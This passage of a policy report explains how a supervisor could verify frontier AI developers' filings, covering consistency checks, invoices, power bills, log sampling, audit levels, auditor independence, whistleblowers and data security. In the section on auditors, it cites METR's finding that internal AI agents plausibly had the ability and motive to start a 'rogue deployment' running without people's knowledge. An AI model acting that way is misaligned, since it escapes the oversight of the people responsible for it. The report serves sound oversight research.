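Some figures also have to agree from one quarter to the next. A company that starts a quarter with 14 unresolved incidents, adds nine and closes 11 should finish with 12. If it reports eight, the analyst can ask what happened to the other four.

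Software can run these checks on every filing within minutes. The checks are good at finding typing errors and missing records, but they would miss carefully falsified figures. If the company changed the average review time to 25 minutes, its 12,000 claimed reviews would need 5,000 hours and the arithmetic would work.

### Suppliers and electricity meters

A developer can falsify its own records more easily than records from outside the company. If it reports 100,000 chips and its cloud providers' invoices cover 115,000, the 15,000 extra chips could supply about 32 million chip-hours in a 90-day quarter. Those chips may not be installed yet, but the analyst can ask the developer about them.

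A supervisor can use invoices to check how much computing capacity a developer bought or rented, but not how the developer used it. Invoices are also no help with capacity from a supplier that the supervisor doesn't know about or has no legal power to question. Google designs its own AI chips and runs its own data centres, so no independent cloud company bills it for much of its capacity. Some outside suppliers have a financial interest in the result of the check, as Amazon does through its stake in Anthropic.

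Electricity bills can help show whether chips that a developer reports as idle are in use. Suppose each chip, including its share of the cooling, draws 1.4 kilowatts when busy and 0.5 when idle. A data centre with 70,000 busy chips and 30,000 idle ones would draw 113 megawatts. If the chips reported as idle were training a model, the data centre would draw 140 megawatts, 24% more.

Smaller runs would be much harder to spot. The distillation example needed about 3,400 chips, and running those instead of leaving them idle would add only 3 megawatts, or under 3%. Extra cooling in a hot month could add as much. The bill also doesn't show whether busy chips were training a model or answering customers, so a developer could hide a large run by reporting it as customer use.

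### Sampled logs

To check how a developer used its chips or reviewed its agents' work, an examiner has to trace reported figures to the underlying records. A small random sample can expose widespread false reporting. If a developer claims 12,000 reviews and 4,000 of them never happened, an examiner who checks ten at random has a 98% chance of finding at least one false claim. If only 120 never happened, the examiner would need to check about 300 for a 95% chance.

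The examiner has to choose the sample, and staff must not be able to rewrite the log once they know which entries the examiner wants. To guard against this, the company could send the supervisor a digital fingerprint of its log every day. A fingerprint is a short code computed from a file, and changing even one entry produces a different code. The supervisor could then detect later changes to the log, but not entries that were false when staff or software wrote them.

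Sampling also misses anything that was never logged. If one team's agents run on a separate system, the examiner could check every recorded review and find nothing wrong. Brundage and colleagues call the general problem completeness. One remedy they propose is compute accounting, in which the auditor looks for chip-hours that the company's reported uses don't explain. A related technique, proof of training, would let a developer show that a given amount of compute produced a given model. Neither is ready for routine use at a frontier developer's scale.

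### What an outside audit can establish

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit justifies. They stress that their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Length and cost | What auditors could find | What they would probably miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Glaring gaps between policies and documents | Anything the company conceals |
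| 2: moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Sloppy practice and cherry-picked results in the areas they sample | Undisclosed training runs and sophisticated fraud |
| 3: high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Most concealment, including major undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself, or collusion between several parties |
| 4: very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Entirely new ways of cheating |

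The paper recommends the first level for all frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Even if every leading company met that goal, auditors could miss a deliberately false filing. In January 2026, the paper described the third level as very difficult at best and the fourth as infeasible, but suggested that the third might be possible by early 2027 with heavy investment.

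Financial auditors still face the same limits after more than a century of practice. Brundage and colleagues conclude that audits have a weak record of detecting deliberate fraud, and that many people wrongly believe a clean audit rules out fraud. A supervisor should therefore ask auditors to state which kinds of misreporting their work could have found.

An accurate audit can also mislead if it covers only part of a company. A developer may have a well-controlled public product and a riskier internal model with wider permissions. An auditor who saw only the product could truthfully confirm its review rate, and the company could then present that rate as typical. For the company in the first table, the auditor would need to check the list of teams before checking any team's numbers.

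### Are there enough independent auditors?

When Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field, it consisted of a few specialist organisations, such as METR and Apollo Research, and a few government bodies. Most evaluators could only send requests to a model and read its answers. They depended on developers' goodwill for access and sometimes for money.

Access has since improved. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. All four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information about how they used them, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). METR concluded that such agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without people's knowledge. This finding is awkward for the companies, which is some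 evidence that an assessor who depends on their cooperation can still criticise them.

But METR is also an embedded evaluator at both Anthropic and OpenAI. A field that relies so heavily on one organisation has little spare capacity and nobody of similar experience to check that organisation's work. The shortage of qualified checkers may be less severe for filings than for models. Tracing a reported review rate back to the underlying records takes people who understand databases and internal controls, and accounting firms already employ many of them. AI specialists would still have to judge whether the reviews were done well.

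Independence may be harder to achieve than capacity. In other fields, a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees can raise doubts about the auditor's independence. An auditor that worked only for five frontier developers, each paying the same, would get 20% of its income from each. To bring that down to 10%, it would have to earn half its income elsewhere.

Enron and Boeing show why the checker's independence matters. Enron, the energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal, paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Andersen therefore had a lot to lose by upsetting Enron, and it was checking work it had helped to design. Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people. Boeing itself had certified 96% of the aircraft's parts on the regulator's behalf, and in internal surveys, 39% of the employees who did this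 work perceived "undue pressure" from managers.

Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes that developers pay auditors' fees into a fund run by the regulator, with a cap on the share of an auditor's income that could come from any one developer. Once enough auditors qualified, the developer would choose one for each area of risk and the government would assign another. Auditors would then have less reason to please the developer, and a lenient auditor chosen by the developer would risk being contradicted by the government's. Using two auditors for each area would also double the demand for them, so this part of the proposal could not start soon.

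Several people who worked on *Frontier AI Auditing* are employed by organisations that assess AI companies, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could gain from a larger market for audits. That is a reason to be cautious about the paper's preference for private auditors over government ones. It does not weaken the paper's account of what audits miss, because that account makes these organisations' own audits look less reliable.

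### Whistleblowers and penalties

An employee may know that a figure is false even when it matches every invoice and log the company shows to outsiders. Brundage and colleagues suggest protected channels for such employees, and bounties for those who reveal compute that is unaccounted for. A bounty would have to be large, because an employee at a frontier developer could lose a high salary and valuable shares.

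Whistleblowers are most useful against deliberate falsehood and selective reporting, because somebody has to decide to mislead, but they are little help with an error that nobody has noticed. A supervisor also cannot assume that all is well because no one has come forward. In the Boeing surveys, 29% of the employees feared consequences if they reported safety concerns, and a company could limit knowledge of a false figure to a few loyal staff. An employee may also mistake a harmless discrepancy for fraud, so an examiner should check a tip before anyone acts on it.

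Penalties deter companies only if they expect someone to find the evidence. Americans for Responsible Innovation therefore proposes penalizing developers for failing to keep the required records as well as for knowingly making false statements. Otherwise, a company could delete its logs and make a lie impossible to prove. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues would have auditors draw an adverse conclusion, as financial auditors do.

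Charnock and colleagues argue that developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because their safety frameworks leave a written record that regulators can use if a claim later proves false. This argument depends on someone discovering the falsehood, and a written record does little to make that more likely. They admit that outsiders can hardly verify a report on internal models without access to those models and the systems around them.

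### A store of secrets

A supervisor needs detailed data to catch misreporting, but the same details would interest spies and competitors. Quarterly filings from every leading developer could reveal which unreleased models are good at cyberattacks, which safeguards are weak and how each company divides its compute. Anyone who broke into the supervisor's systems could steal every company's data at once.

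A supervisor that holds copies of developers' records adds to the risk of theft, even if its security is better than theirs. Suppose, using invented figures, that each of five developers has a 5% chance per year of having such records stolen. On average, 0.25 companies a year would lose theirs. If the supervisor held copies from all five and had a 2% chance per year of a break-in, the average would rise to 0.35. The records are also at risk where they are now. Brundage and colleagues report that thieves have stolen AI research from at least two frontier developers, and they think there have probably been more cases.

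*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for making developers obtain a regulator's approval before they train or release their largest models, treats security at the regulator as a condition for starting the scheme. That includes vetting staff as well as protecting computers. Beyond this, a supervisor can reduce what a thief could take, but most ways of doing so make it harder to spot a troubled company:

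| Method | What it protects | Cost in screening power |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregation: the supervisor receives industry totals | Each company's own figures | High: one company's bad quarter can disappear in the total |
| Delayed release: the supervisor sees data at once and others see them later | Product plans and new research | None for the supervisor, but outside experts cannot warn it in time |
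| Inspection on the developer's premises: records stay with the company | Logs, safeguard details and model internals | Moderate: analysts cannot easily compare companies or recheck old data |
| Separate access levels: each official sees only some fields | The full picture of any one company | Low to moderate: nobody may notice a pattern that spans several fields |

An industry average can hide a large change at one company. If one of five equal-sized companies let its review rate fall from 40% to 10%, the average would fall only to 34%. Aggregation also doesn't fully protect companies' figures. If only two companies do a certain kind of work, each can subtract its own figure from the published total to learn the other's.

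Charnock and colleagues suggest normalised figures as another option. A developer could set its internal compute in the first quarter at 100 and report later quarters relative to that. An analyst would see a jump from 100 to 180, but could not compare the company's size with others' or check its chip-hours against supplier invoices. The supervisor could address this by having an examiner check the original figure once, on the company's premises.

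On-site inspection has precedents in company mergers, where a "clean team" reads the other side's secrets but stays out of decisions in which it could misuse them. On-site inspection hinders screening much less if companies file the figures and keep only the underlying records on site, as in the blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation.

Cryptography may eventually let companies disclose even less. With a zero-knowledge proof, a company could prove a statement about its private data, such as that it reviewed at least 25% of changes, without revealing anything else. But the company would still pass if its true rate fell from 44% to 26%. To catch such a drop, the supervisor would have to decide in advance to ask for a second proof, for example that the rate had not fallen by more than five points. Brundage and colleagues say such proofs need to become much more efficient before companies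 can use them at scale. In a related approach, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tested models in protected hardware that hides each side's secrets from the other, but only small models that were not in commercial use.

Access can also be divided among agencies. Kolt and colleagues suggest that cybersecurity and biosecurity agencies might each receive the reports in their own field. A thief would get less from any one break-in, but an analyst who saw only one field might miss a case like Company A's, in which two figures were unremarkable separately but worrying together. Software could compute the combined score and show the analyst only the result.

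### Secrecy and trust

People who worry about security argue that a government should not create a new target for theft to reduce a risk it cannot yet measure. Some disclosures could do harm even if nothing is stolen. Charnock and colleagues warn that if a company publicly revealed a large shift of compute towards internal research, its competitors might speed up their own. Other critics reply that without mandatory data, the public has to trust companies that profit from being believed, which Brundage and colleagues describe as companies "checking their own homework".

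Checking reports and protecting their contents conflict less for a screening form than for an examination, because the form contains mostly counts, rates and dates. A thief who learned that a company reviewed 37% of its agents' changes would gain far less than one who learned how to get past its monitors. For most of the data, the company can therefore file the numbers and keep the records on site. The main exceptions are the existence of an unreleased model and the dates when safeguards were off. Both are sensitive and the supervisor needs both promptly, so only a few vetted officials should see them.

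If filings were confidential, the public would still have to take their contents on trust, but it would have the supervisor's word as well as the developer's. A public statement like the one in METR's report on the four companies could make that easier to accept. METR states that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. A supervisor could publish a similar statement every year, along with the number of filings it checked against original records, how many contained errors, and how many of those errors it judged deliberate.
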